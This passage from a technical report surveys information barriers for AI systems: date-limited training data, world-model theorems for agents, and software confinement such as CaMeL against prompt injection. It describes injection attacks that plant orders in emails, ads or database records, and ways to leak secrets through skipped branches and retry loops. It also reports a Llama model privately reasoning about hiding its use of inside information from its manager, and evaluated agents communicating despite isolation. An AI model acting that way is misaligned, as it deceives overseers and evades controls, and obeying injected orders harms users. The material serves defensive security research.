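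Later training can reintroduce the excluded knowledge. Developers normally teach a model to follow instructions by showing it examples written by people or models with present-day knowledge. To limit this problem, He and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to discard any examples that depended on knowledge from after 1999. They kept more than 425,000 examples but admit that the filter may have missed some that should have been discarded. Yan and colleagues used a stricter rule. They took their examples from each year's own documents, and a program rejected any example containing words that were not in its source document, apart from basic connecting words.

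Information about later events could still get in through the modern models that selected the documents and turned them into questions and answers, because those models were trained on more recent text. If they favoured documents about companies that later became important, their selection would reflect that outcome. This would be derivative use of the kind that worried the Supreme Court in *Kastigar*. The effect is probably small, but checking individual words can't rule it out.

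The models are less capable mostly because they are small and had limited training. ChronoGPT-Instruct's 1999 version won only 12.6% of comparisons with an ordinary model of similar size, but the 2024 version won just 16.8%, so missing information about recent events can't be the main problem. The ordinary model had trained on about 31 times as much text.

The DatedGPT models also lost little by not knowing recent events. On a set of standard tests, the 2013 version averaged 39.4 and the 2024 version 41.8, while ordinary models of similar size averaged between 36.6 and 41.1. But all of these models are weak. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with four options per question, the DatedGPT models scored about 23%, no better than guessing. Training each one took the equivalent of about 2,000 hours on a single A100 chip. A company that wanted a top model for every cutoff date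 would have to repeat training, its most expensive step, for each date.

These small models are still useful for measuring lookahead bias, because the versions differ little except in their training text. Yan and colleagues had the 2024 version rate 61,290 old headlines and compared its ratings with those of versions whose training data ended the year before each headline. The earlier versions' ratings predicted returns, and the 2024 version's ratings predicted them about a sixth more strongly. Where the two sets of ratings disagreed, the difference also predicted returns, as would happen if the 2024 version had memorized some of the outcomes.

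Better text in later years could also have helped the 2024 version, but the researchers think this unlikely because a similar series of models did not improve steadily with later cutoffs. This study differs from the central-bank study mainly in sample size, and a small advantage that is clear in 61,000 headlines can be undetectable in 50 quarters of economic growth.

Developers can also filter training data by subject instead of by date. This is harder in one way, because a web page comes with a collection date but no reliable label for subjects such as dangerous biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering the training data of open-weight models gives them safeguards that resist tampering. This matters because anyone who downloads such a model can try to train the missing material back in. An instruction to ignore the material gives no protection, since the user can delete the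 instruction. But filtering doesn't stop a model from using a missing fact that someone supplies in the prompt.

### Working out what was left out

A model may also infer a missing fact from what remains in its training text. Forecasting is partly this kind of inference, and the models in these studies could do it to a limited extent. GPT-5.1 scored 0.21 on questions whose answers it could not have seen, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. DatedGPT's ratings predicted share returns in years its models' training text did not cover.

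The central-bank study found that models could do better than chance without memory of the outcome. Models from date-limited families reached an AUC of up to 0.64 on the question about economic growth. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute this to general expectations about dates and periods that happened to match the economy's record. The evidence for real inference is weak, because a model whose training text ended in 2011 scored about 0.6 on later quarters, with a margin of error that included 0.5, the score expected by chance.

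These results concern broad tendencies and uncertain events. None of the experiments removed a single definite fact, such as a particular company's upcoming takeover, and then tested whether a model could reconstruct it. Doing so would better test whether filtering can keep a specific secret from a capable model.

Inference from permitted text does not count as a leak here, because the model would have given the same answer if the missing fact had been different but the training text had stayed the same. This standard is enough for a bank, whose traders are allowed to guess that a takeover is coming. But a correct guess is as bad as a leak for a developer who wants a model to remain ignorant of something dangerous.

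### Finding barred knowledge inside a model

Researchers have several ways to look for barred knowledge, and a positive result is usually worth much more than a negative one.

| Method | If it finds something | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's written reasoning | Good evidence about that answer | Very little reassurance |
| Comparing many decisions | Good evidence of a leak, but not of which decisions it affected | Some reassurance if the sample is large |
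| Asking for the fact directly | Shows that the model may remember it, not that it used it | Some reassurance that the memory isn't there |
| Reading internal activity | Could show that the knowledge is active while the model decides | Too early to say |

Models sometimes reveal in their written reasoning that they used information they should have ignored. In the insider-tip experiment, Llama-3.1-70B wrote in its private reasoning that it had relied on inside information and needed to hide this from its manager. Qwen3, forecasting inflation from figures for August 2008, referred to a fall in oil prices that mostly happened in the following months. A monitor that read these passages would have caught both cases.

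The forecasting experiments showed that knowledge of later events can affect a model's forecasts even when its explanations don't refer to them. The absence of such references is therefore much weaker evidence that the model ignored what it knew. Poor auditing doesn't explain this result. Li and colleagues had people recheck 36 explanations, and these reviewers agreed with the automated audit 94% of the time about whether the model had referred to later events.

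Comparing decisions is currently the most reliable method because it doesn't depend on what the model reports about itself. But it needs an accurate baseline. A researcher who assumed that a model without the knowledge would score 0.5 on the central-bank question could mistake a score of 0.64 for evidence of memory. The method also requires many decisions and can't show whether memory affected any particular one, so it is much more useful for testing a model before release than for deciding whether to block a specific trade.

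Asking a model for the fact directly is quick and can work well, as the Kodak question shows. But a model that remembers Kodak's rise may still judge a headline on its merits. The Llama study had to combine this method with a comparison of forecasts to show that memory had an effect.

Some researchers instead test whether a document was in the training data by measuring how well the model predicts its wording. Arunkumar and colleagues tried this on OLMo-2, an open model whose training text anyone can search. Among documents of the same type and year, the score hardly distinguished those in the training text from those missing from it (AUC 0.54). Searching the text directly was more useful. The last Federal Reserve document it found was from November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff, so a developer's stated date is only a rough guide to what a model's training data contains.

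Reading a model's internal activity could in principle show whether a single decision relied on knowledge the model was supposed to ignore. One technique uses a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break this activity into separate features, some of which people can recognise and label. If a feature associated with the 2008 crash became active while a model was making a forecast that was supposed to ignore the crash, that would be suspicious, but the feature might have no effect on the forecast. A researcher would have to suppress the feature and see whether the forecast changed, which would be the leak test carried out inside the model. Eliseev and Seleznev mention such tools as a promising way to find hidden influences but did not use them. They regard systematically detecting differences between a model's explanation and its real reasons as an open problem.

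## Why capable planners contain predictions, and how predictions become plans

Developers who leave a fact out of a model's training data assume that the model can do its job without it. This is often true of a single secret, just as a bank's traders can trade competently without knowing about a takeover. But a system that carries out long tasks may also need general knowledge of what its actions lead to. If it didn't, developers could keep the world model in one system and let a separate policy act without access to it.

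In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that machines could behave intelligently by reacting to what they sense, without an internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a limit to this in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, anyone who can question it about such goals can work out from its answers roughly how its environment behaves.

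### Goals and failure rates

In the theorem, P is the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. If a sticky door opens 30% of the time when a warehouse robot pushes it, P for that outcome is 0.3. A list of these probabilities for every state and action is a world model.

A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as fetching a box, opening the door and returning to the charger. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also include alternative sequences, in which case n is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine itself or find an engineer. To choose well, the robot has to compare its chances of success under each option, so its choice indicates which option it treats as more likely to work.

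The agent may fall short of the best possible agent by up to a set proportion, δ, called its failure rate. If the best possible robot would achieve a goal 80% of the time, a robot with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. The theorem requires this for every goal up to depth n, though the proof uses only a small set of those goals. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent was built or trained.

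### Recovering a probability from choices

To find out how often the door opens, an investigator gives the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times. Or it can press a blue button and then push the door ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. The buttons only show which option the robot has chosen. The investigator repeats the offer with different values of k.

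| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A perfect robot switches from blue to red at k = 3, and dividing 3 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3 for P. The switch shows that P is between about 0.26 and 0.35, and more pushes would narrow the range. The investigator can estimate P from the robot's choice of button alone, without watching it push the door.

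An imperfect robot may press the wrong button, but only when the two alternatives are about equally likely to succeed. With δ = 0.1, it can choose the worse alternative only if that alternative is at least 90% as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 2, the worse alternative is less than two-thirds as likely to succeed, so this robot must switch in the same place as a perfect one.

In general, the estimate P̂ satisfies

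|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The left side is the error in the estimate. On the right, P is the true probability, n is the greatest depth at which the agent meets the performance requirement, and δ is its failure rate. Each push takes two sub-goals, one to reach the door and push it and one for the result. The button takes one more, so testing N pushes requires a depth of 2N + 1. The table gives the largest possible error when P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1.

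| Depth n | Pushes | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.105 |
| 201 | 100 | 0.053 |

At depth 3, the bound is useless because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can't be wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 201, the agent's choices must reveal that probability to within about five percentage points.

This requirement applies even to an agent with a poor success rate, if its goals are long enough. With a δ of 0.9, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but the error still can't exceed 0.105 once n reaches 451.

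The bound is much weaker for rare events. For an event that happens once in a thousand attempts, with n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.0033, more than three times the event's probability. The agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the requirement. A developer who wanted to check an agent's recovered world model for rare accidents would therefore need much deeper goals.

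Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 600, the average error was 0.155 for the least experienced agents and 0.031 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's performance requirement. The procedure still worked because the agents did well on average.

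The experiment is good evidence for the recovery procedure but not for the claim that agents without a built-in model develop one, because the researchers gave every agent an explicit world model and a planner. For the most experienced agents, the error stopped falling at a depth of about 200, which suggests that the remaining error came from mistakes in the agents' own models.

### Agents that look one step ahead

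The recovery fails for agents that optimize only for the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent chooses perfectly, its choices can't be used to narrow the range of any individual probability.

Suppose the robot can push the door or pull it, and its only goal is for the door to be open immediately afterwards. If it pushes, the investigator learns that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling. But pushing might work 90% of the time and pulling 80%, or both might work 1% of the time. Asking about other immediate results doesn't help, because the robot's answers only rank actions and don't reveal the probability of any result. In the proof, every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

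This leaves some room for short-horizon designs. A system that only ever chooses the best next step doesn't need the probabilities that a long-term planner needs, but it still needs enough information about consequences to choose the better action. The theorem also doesn't show that such a system lacks a world model. A language model trained on much of the internet has learned a great deal about long-term consequences, and asking it for one step at a time doesn't remove that knowledge.

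A long-horizon system can also be built from short-horizon parts. If a program calls a one-step agent repeatedly and chooses each immediate goal to serve a distant one, the combined system may meet the theorem's requirement. Its choices would then reveal the probabilities even though the one-step agent's choices don't. The knowledge missing from the one-step agent could be in the program or in the person who sets the immediate goals. Developers would have to test the whole system to know whether it was short-sighted.

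### What the theorem assumes

The original proof requires an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states must stay the same over time. The agent must see the complete state, and its policy must be deterministic, meaning that it always responds the same way to the same history and goal. Real environments often break these conditions. A bankrupt bank can't return to its earlier state, and the odds in a financial market change.

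*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random. The theorem covers such an agent only if its δ is below 0.5, because a robot that tossed a coin to pick a button, and then did everything else perfectly, would succeed half the time without knowing anything about the door. Below that limit, the guarantee is weaker than for a deterministic agent. With P at 0.5 and δ at 0.1, the largest error is about 0.19 after 25 pushes, compared with 0.105 for a deterministic agent, and about 0.08 after 100 pushes, compared with 0.053.

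Cifuentes also dropped the requirement that the agent see the complete state, but this part of the result is less useful than it sounds. The goals still refer to what actually happens, so a robot that couldn't see the door could open it the right number of times without ever finding out. The goals also have no deadline, so after pressing a button the robot can do as well as possible by wandering at random until it has pushed the door often enough. Cifuentes points out that a time penalty might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, it might not need to know the probabilities at all.

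The extension also shows that simpler goals are enough for a deterministic agent. The investigator can ask whether the robot would rather bet on r openings in a row or s failures in a row, instead of counting openings. Varying r and s reveals P with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original bound.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes a different condition. The original theorem requires good performance on every goal in the test, while Nayebi's results require it only on average. This describes AI agents more realistically, since they often do well overall but fail badly at particular tasks. Nayebi also deals with incomplete information by having the agent bet on what it will observe. A single either-or bet reveals little, because the best bet is the same whether an event has a 60% or a 90% chance. But if the agent chooses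 between betting on the event and entering lotteries with known odds, the point at which it switches reveals the probability.

An agent's knowledge can also be very uneven. Many online tasks depend on a single critical step, such as logging in or submitting a form, and an agent can complete them while being wrong about much of the rest of the website. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect deterministic agent whose choices depend only on its goal and current state can't keep its failure rate below any fixed limit short of 100% for goals of every depth. This is consistent with the original theorem, which sets a maximum depth, but it means we can't assume δ stays the same as n grows. Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. Their test takes the true probability as an input, so it can only confirm that an agent has learned a probability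 the tester already knows.

In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for agents that follow instructions in ordinary language. They showed that an agent able to carry out a broad range of such instructions must have a partial world model, which covers the states and actions relevant to what users want. In tabletop robotics tasks, planners with partial models had fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than planners with full world models.

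These results make the basic finding more robust but narrower. A capable agent must know about the parts of the world its goals depend on, but it may know nothing about the rest.

### Information without a separate model

The theorem proves that the agent's policy carries enough information to reconstruct a world model, but not that the agent contains a distinct model or consults one when it plans. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown how an agent uses the information.

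A huge lookup table could meet the requirement by listing only the correct first move and every later move for each either-or goal. An investigator could work out the door's probability from the point where the entries change from blue to red, but no part of the table would contain the number 0.3 or calculate what happens when the robot pushes. A neural network could have a more recognisable internal model, or it could spread the information among many parts that also do other things. So developers can't count on finding a component to remove or put behind an information barrier.

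The leak test described earlier gives the same result for the table as for any other agent. Suppose the barred knowledge is how often the door opens. Take the either-or goal with k = 5 and change only P, from 0.3 to 0.7. When P is 0.3, red is the best button and succeeds 95% of the time, but when P is 0.7, red succeeds only 15% of the time and blue succeeds 85% of the time. A robot that is capable in both warehouses must press a different button in each, which counts as a leak. A working information barrier would make it fail in one of them.

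The theorem applies to general knowledge of how an environment behaves, not to every fact about it. A takeover bid is a particular hidden event, and nobody expects a trader who hasn't heard about it to do as well as one who has. The theorem is therefore compatible with keeping a specific secret from a capable agent, but it is a strong objection to building an agent that can carry out long plans without knowing what its actions are likely to do.

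Some safety proposals need an accurate world model to check an agent's plans, and researchers may struggle to build one for a complicated environment. Richens and colleagues suggest that they could instead extract the model from a capable agent, since the extracted model would become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks. So far they have done this only in the 20-state environment, where the full model already has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. The method would need to become much more efficient to work in a realistic environment.

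### Turning a predictor into a planner

Going from prediction to action is much easier, at least for a predictor that can compare the effects of different actions. A few lines of ordinary program code are enough:

```
repeat until the goal is reached:
    for each available action a:
        score[a] = predictor("How likely is the goal if I do a?")
    carry out the action with the highest score
```

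A scaffold is code that calls a model repeatedly and acts on its outputs. This scaffold is a policy, even though the predictor inside it only produces probabilities.

Suppose a company's server has failed and the program can restart it, restore last night's backup or switch to a spare disk. The company wants the server running within an hour. The table shows the predictor's answers for this goal and for a more careful version of it.

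| Action | Running within an hour | Running within an hour with today's data intact |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Restore last night's backup | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Switch to the spare disk | 0.40 | 0.30 |

With the first goal, the program restores the backup and almost certainly destroys the day's data. With the second, it restarts the server. The predictor is the same in both cases, and its answers may be perfectly accurate. The program makes the destructive choice because someone wrote a careless goal into the scaffold. Training the predictor to have no goals of its own, which a later section discusses, would not prevent this.

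A better planner evaluates sequences of actions. With three possible actions at each of five steps, there are 243 sequences, which a program can easily check. For longer plans, it can limit its search to the most promising sequences. Zhu describes a common method in which the program finds the best sequence, carries out only its first action, observes the result and plans again. Repeated planning keeps early prediction errors from ruining the whole plan.

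A developer can also use the predictor as a simulator and train a separate policy in it by rewarding good simulated results. The trained policy can then act without consulting the predictor, so switching the predictor off would not stop the system from using what the policy had learned.

An accurate prediction of someone else's decision can serve as a decision, without any scoring. If a model has learned from records of skilled engineers at work, a program can use the model to predict what an engineer would do next, and then do it. Zhu notes that such policies are limited by the quality of the people they imitate, and that small mistakes can lead them into situations the records don't cover.

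### When the conversion fails

Some predictors can't be used directly in a planner. A model trained on videos with no record of the actions behind them predicts what usually happens next, averaged over what people did. It can't directly predict what would happen if a robot pushed a door. Zhu explains that developers can train an additional model, on a smaller set of recordings with labelled actions, to infer which action would produce a predicted change. Even then, the robot may be unable to cause some of the predicted changes.

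A predictor can also mislead a planner by learning a correlation. If engineers switch to the spare disk only after the worst failures, the records will show that servers rarely recover quickly after a switch. The predictor may then give a low probability of quick recovery for a minor failure, even though switching would work well. Planning requires the probability that an action will succeed if the program chooses it, which can differ from how often the action succeeded when engineers chose it.

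Choosing the action with the highest predicted score favors actions that the predictor overestimates. If it greatly overestimates one action out of a thousand, a program that compares them all will likely choose that one. Such overestimates tend to occur in situations unlike the training data, where Zhu warns that planning with a learned model becomes unreliable. These errors make a converted predictor a worse and possibly more dangerous planner, but people can still run it.

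An agent that succeeds at a broad range of long-term goals must therefore have predictive knowledge of what those goals depend on. A predictor doesn't need a policy, but someone can add one, and companies may have strong commercial reasons to do so.

Restricting the predictor's output to a single number, one of the barriers described at the start, does little to prevent this, because the server program needs only three numbers to choose an action. Limiting the number of questions would hinder long plans more, but a person could still ask about the three most plausible actions and carry out the best one. To keep a useful predictor from becoming part of an agent, its developers would have to control who can question it and what those people connect to its answers.

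## Software barriers between separate AI components

If a predictor and the program that acts on its answers are separate pieces of software, other code can check every message between them. Programmers can make a channel they have written themselves the only connection between the two programs, whereas a bank has to trust its lenders not to pass on information in conversation. Computer scientists have worked on such barriers since the 1970s, and some of their ideas are now used to protect AI agents that read email and web pages.

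### Confining a program

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could use someone else's program without the program passing her data to its owner. Suppose an online service calculates her tax. The service needs her salary, and its owner needs a copy of the bill. Even if the service can't send the owner anything else, it can hide the salary in the bill. A charge of €20.47 could mean she earns about €47,000. The cents can take 100 values, so each bill can carry up to 6.6 bits of information this way.

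Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, because the owner has a right to see it. The trading limit set by a bank's risk managers is a similar channel. A covert channel is one that nobody intended for sending information. The tax program could calculate heavily for a second to send a one and sit idle for a second to send a zero, and another program on the same machine could read the message from the changes in speed. Lampson noted that a suitable code will get the message through as long as there is any change in speed, however small.

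The customer can stop the service from hiding data in the bill by calculating the charge herself from published prices, so that the owner can only accept or reject it. Covert channels are harder to close. The operating system would have to control the program's visible effects on the machine, for example by slowing it down or adding fake disk activity. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded in 1975 that this would make systems unreasonably slow. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit how much information a covert channel can carry. However, in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that limiting how much information capable agents can leak does not necessarily limit the harm they can do with it.

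Lampson also required a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next. A language model with fixed weights meets this condition if each call starts with a blank conversation, but not if the model can save notes for later calls. Isolation can also fail in practice. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated during an evaluation communicated with each other, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

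### Non-interference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a precise definition of a barrier that holds. Suppose a bank's lenders and traders share a computer system. Let w be any sequence of commands that they type, and let w′ be the same sequence with all the lenders' commands deleted. The lenders do not interfere with the traders if, for every w,

what a trader sees after w = what a trader sees after w′.

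If a trader searches for a file about the takeover, the system must return "no such file" whether or not a lender has created one. Returning "access denied" would reveal that the file exists.

This condition is stricter than the leak test because it applies to everything the traders see, not just what they do. But it covers only what they learn through the system. Goguen and Meseguer did not try to describe information that reaches users by other routes, and they excluded conclusions users can draw from information they are allowed to have.

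### A rule that depends on what someone has read

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned the financial barrier into a rule that a computer could apply. Suppose an advisory firm holds files on a bank and two competing oil companies. A new analyst may open any of them, but once she opens one oil company's files, the computer blocks her from the other's. She can still open the bank's.

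A rule about reading isn't enough, because the analyst could copy A's plans into the bank's files, where a colleague who works on B could read them. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule about writing. A user may not write to one company's files if she can read another company's, unless the other data has been disguised so that nobody can tell which company it describes. This means an analyst who has opened files on two companies can't write to either. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, found this too restrictive and proposed adding barriers as information moves.

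The computer counts only the files that a user has opened on that system, so an analyst who worked for oil company B last year starts with a blank record and can open company A's files immediately.

### Keeping untrusted text out of an agent's plan

An AI agent that handles email has to use what the messages contain. But a stranger can send a message that tells it to forward the user's files, for example, and the agent may obey. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The untrusted text is the barred knowledge here, and the barrier has to keep it from determining the agent's actions.

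CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides the agent into two models. A planner reads the user's request and writes a short program before it sees any outside data. A quarantined model reads the outside data but can't use any tools. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which the agent has to find Bob's email address in a group chat and tell him about a meeting. Slightly simplified, the plan is:

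```
messages = read_channel("general")
email = quarantined_model("Extract Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, carries out the plan. It fetches the chat messages, passes them to the quarantined model and stores the reply under the name "email". The planner never receives the messages or the address. The interpreter also labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and checks these labels against the company's policies before it uses a tool.

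If a chat message contains an order to delete the user's files, the agent doesn't delete them, because the plan has no step that deletes files. The most an attacker can do is trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. The labels can guard against that too, because they mark the address as coming from messages that a stranger could have written, and a policy can forbid the agent from writing to such an address. But the same policy also stops the agent when the address is correct.

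### What the protection costs

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with attacks hidden in the data. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and performed about as well on the tasks as an unprotected agent. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report a less favourable result in *The LLMbda Calculus*, after running CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, whose planner can mark specific outside data as trusted in advance. The attack figures include only completed runs.

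| System | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 432 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, may not trust outside data | Not tested | 26 of 48 | Not tested | 0 of 432 |

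Even with its policies off, CaMeL stopped almost every attack. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, no plan for the task would normally include the step the attacker needed. Turning the policies on stopped the remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The size of that drop is uncertain because there were only 16 tasks. But a similar system, TypeGuard, completed 15 of 21 tasks in AgentDojo's workplace-chat tests without its policies and only 8 with them, so the drop is probably real.

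Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data came from doesn't distinguish an honest file from a forged one when the user has told the agent to follow it. CaMeL's developers ran into the same attack and consider it outside what their system is meant to stop.

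### Holes in the tracking

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's labels can miss information that travels through a step the program skips. Their example involves a customer's bank balance, but the same trick works with news of a takeover:

```
buy = True
flag = True
if takeover_coming:
    flag = False
if flag:
    buy = False
if buy:
    place_order()
```

The program places an order only if a takeover is coming. In that case it changes "flag", and the interpreter labels "flag" as secret. The program then skips the line that would have changed "buy". The interpreter labels only the variables that the program changes, so "buy" keeps its public label and the order goes through, even though the unchanged value of "buy" reveals that a takeover is coming.

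CaMeL's retry loop can also leak secrets, which makes it a covert channel in Lampson's sense. If a plan fails, code outside the interpreter starts another attempt, and nothing tracks what information reaches that code. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it, and enough attempts can reveal all of it.

To rule out such holes, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and used a proof-checking program to verify that its interpreter satisfies a form of non-interference. Like the leak test, the guarantee compares probabilities. Suppose the same program runs once with good news and once with bad news, and someone who isn't allowed to see the news watches the public output. Then

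D ≤ (q₁ + q₂) / 2.

D measures how much the news changes the program's output. It is half the sum, over all possible outputs, of the absolute difference between an output's probability with good news and its probability with bad news. The program fails to finish with probability q₁ given good news and q₂ given bad news, counting runs halted by a policy check as unfinished. If every run finishes, D is zero and the output reveals nothing about the news. If 10% of runs fail to finish with good news and 20% with bad news, D is at most 0.15.

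The proof also shows that a decision to trust outside data can't cause a secret to leak. The decision can still be a mistake, as the forged payment file illustrates.

### Agents that read screens or work in teams

CaMeL checks its policies while the plan is running. If a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network, CaMeL may not detect the missing approval until hours into the work. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks every path through the plan before any step runs. If a path could break a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planner how, so that the planner can write a better plan. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop could end after any number of rounds, so it may reject some safe plans.

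Planning in advance is harder for an agent that operates ordinary programs by clicking, because it can't know what will be on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out what to do in each situation it could foresee. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. They tested the design on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the barrier. With the barrier, the agent completed 31 at the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The 62 is optimistic, since a user would need some way to tell which attempt had worked.

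The agent with the barrier used 1.88 times as much text as the unprotected agent. Fides, a similar system that calls the planner again after every step, used 29.6 times as much.

Outside data could still affect which branch the agent took. In one test, an advertisement posed as a cookie notice, so the agent followed the branch for dismissing cookie notices and clicked on the advertisement. Versions of the attack got past both kinds of extra check the researchers tried. The plan guarantees that an attacker can't add a step, a property called control-flow integrity. This is weaker than non-interference, which would also forbid the attacker from influencing the choice between steps already in the plan, and such influence counts as a leak under the leak test.

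Putting a barrier around each agent also doesn't protect a team of agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised the reply and pasted the summary into its instructions to a messaging agent. The database contained a hidden order to email the information to an outsider. The messaging agent treated everything from the coordinator as trusted, so its planner read the order and added the email to its plan. News of CIGNA's losses reached First Boston's trader in much the same way, through a research analyst who had a good reason to know it.

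The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives the agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that contains data from a tool. They tested it on five models, with 949 attacked runs per model for each kind of protection. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs with no protection, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and none with multi-CaMeL. But the benchmark's attacks may be too easy to resist, because GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection. Multi-CaMeL also uses CaMeL's interpreter, so it has the same weakness involving skipped steps.

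In a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the corresponding drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Models that plan better seem to lose less, probably because their plans cover more of what could happen.

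### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Software can also search for barred content and try to block it, but one model can influence another without passing it any recognisable content. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes picked up the preference for cats, answering "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal.

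A filter had nothing to remove, because the numbers never mentioned cats. The teacher's preference for cats probably changed slightly which numbers it produced. Cloud and colleagues found the effect when the teacher and student had started from the same weights. In that case, learning to imitate the teacher's numbers pushes the student's weights in roughly the direction that gave the teacher its preference, so the student acquires the preference too. The effect largely disappears when the student starts from different weights.

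It is unclear how widely this applies. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also in a small Qwen model, and another group found it in a small Gemma model. But the 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small set of additions. If so, developers who retrain all of a model's weights may not need to worry about the effect. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains customers' versions of its models, so outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the GPT results.

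Recording where the numbers came from would work better than searching them. If every output of the cat-loving teacher had a label, a developer could keep all of it out of the student's training data without knowing how the numbers transmit the trait. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracking methods for AI agents, similarly notes that unsafe behaviour can arise "from influence, not content alone". But such labels are easy to lose. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) points out that data can also influence an agent when a model rewords it, bases a decision on it or saves it for a later session. Cai and Wen's tool looks for these routes only in an audit after the agent has run.

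### Knowledge already in the weights

All the systems that track data for agents follow what enters a model's conversation, but not what the model learned in training. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes CaMeL as treating the model as a black box and controlling only the data that flows around it. The proof by Garby and colleagues has the same limit. Their language labels a model's reply according to the conversation that produced it, so a reply to a conversation without secrets counts as public. DeepSeek-V3.1 made lower forecasts because it recognised November 2008, but its prompt contained nothing barred, so these systems would have labelled the forecasts clean.

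CaMeL's planner and quarantined reader can be the same model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues used one model for both roles in each test. This is fine for stopping prompt injection, because the planner's conversation never contains the attacker's text. But the separation would not keep a fact from the planner if the model had learned it in training. Likewise, seating two bank employees on different floors would not keep a takeover secret from them if both had already read the file.

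Non-interference could cover the weights if training counted as part of the system. But checking it would mean retraining the model without the barred documents and comparing its answers with the original's, and developers who pay for the retraining might as well use the retrained model.

An easier option is to label a whole model according to its training data. If a firm trained a model on its customers' orders, all the model's answers would carry the same restrictions as the orders, so the firm's own traders couldn't use them. This would address the problem Anderson raised after the Virtu case, because it doesn't depend on finding traces of the orders inside the model. But it requires a complete record of the training data, including any output from other models. It also works only for models with narrow training data. A model trained on much of the internet would carry so many restrictions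 that a firm would have to stop using it or ignore the restrictions.

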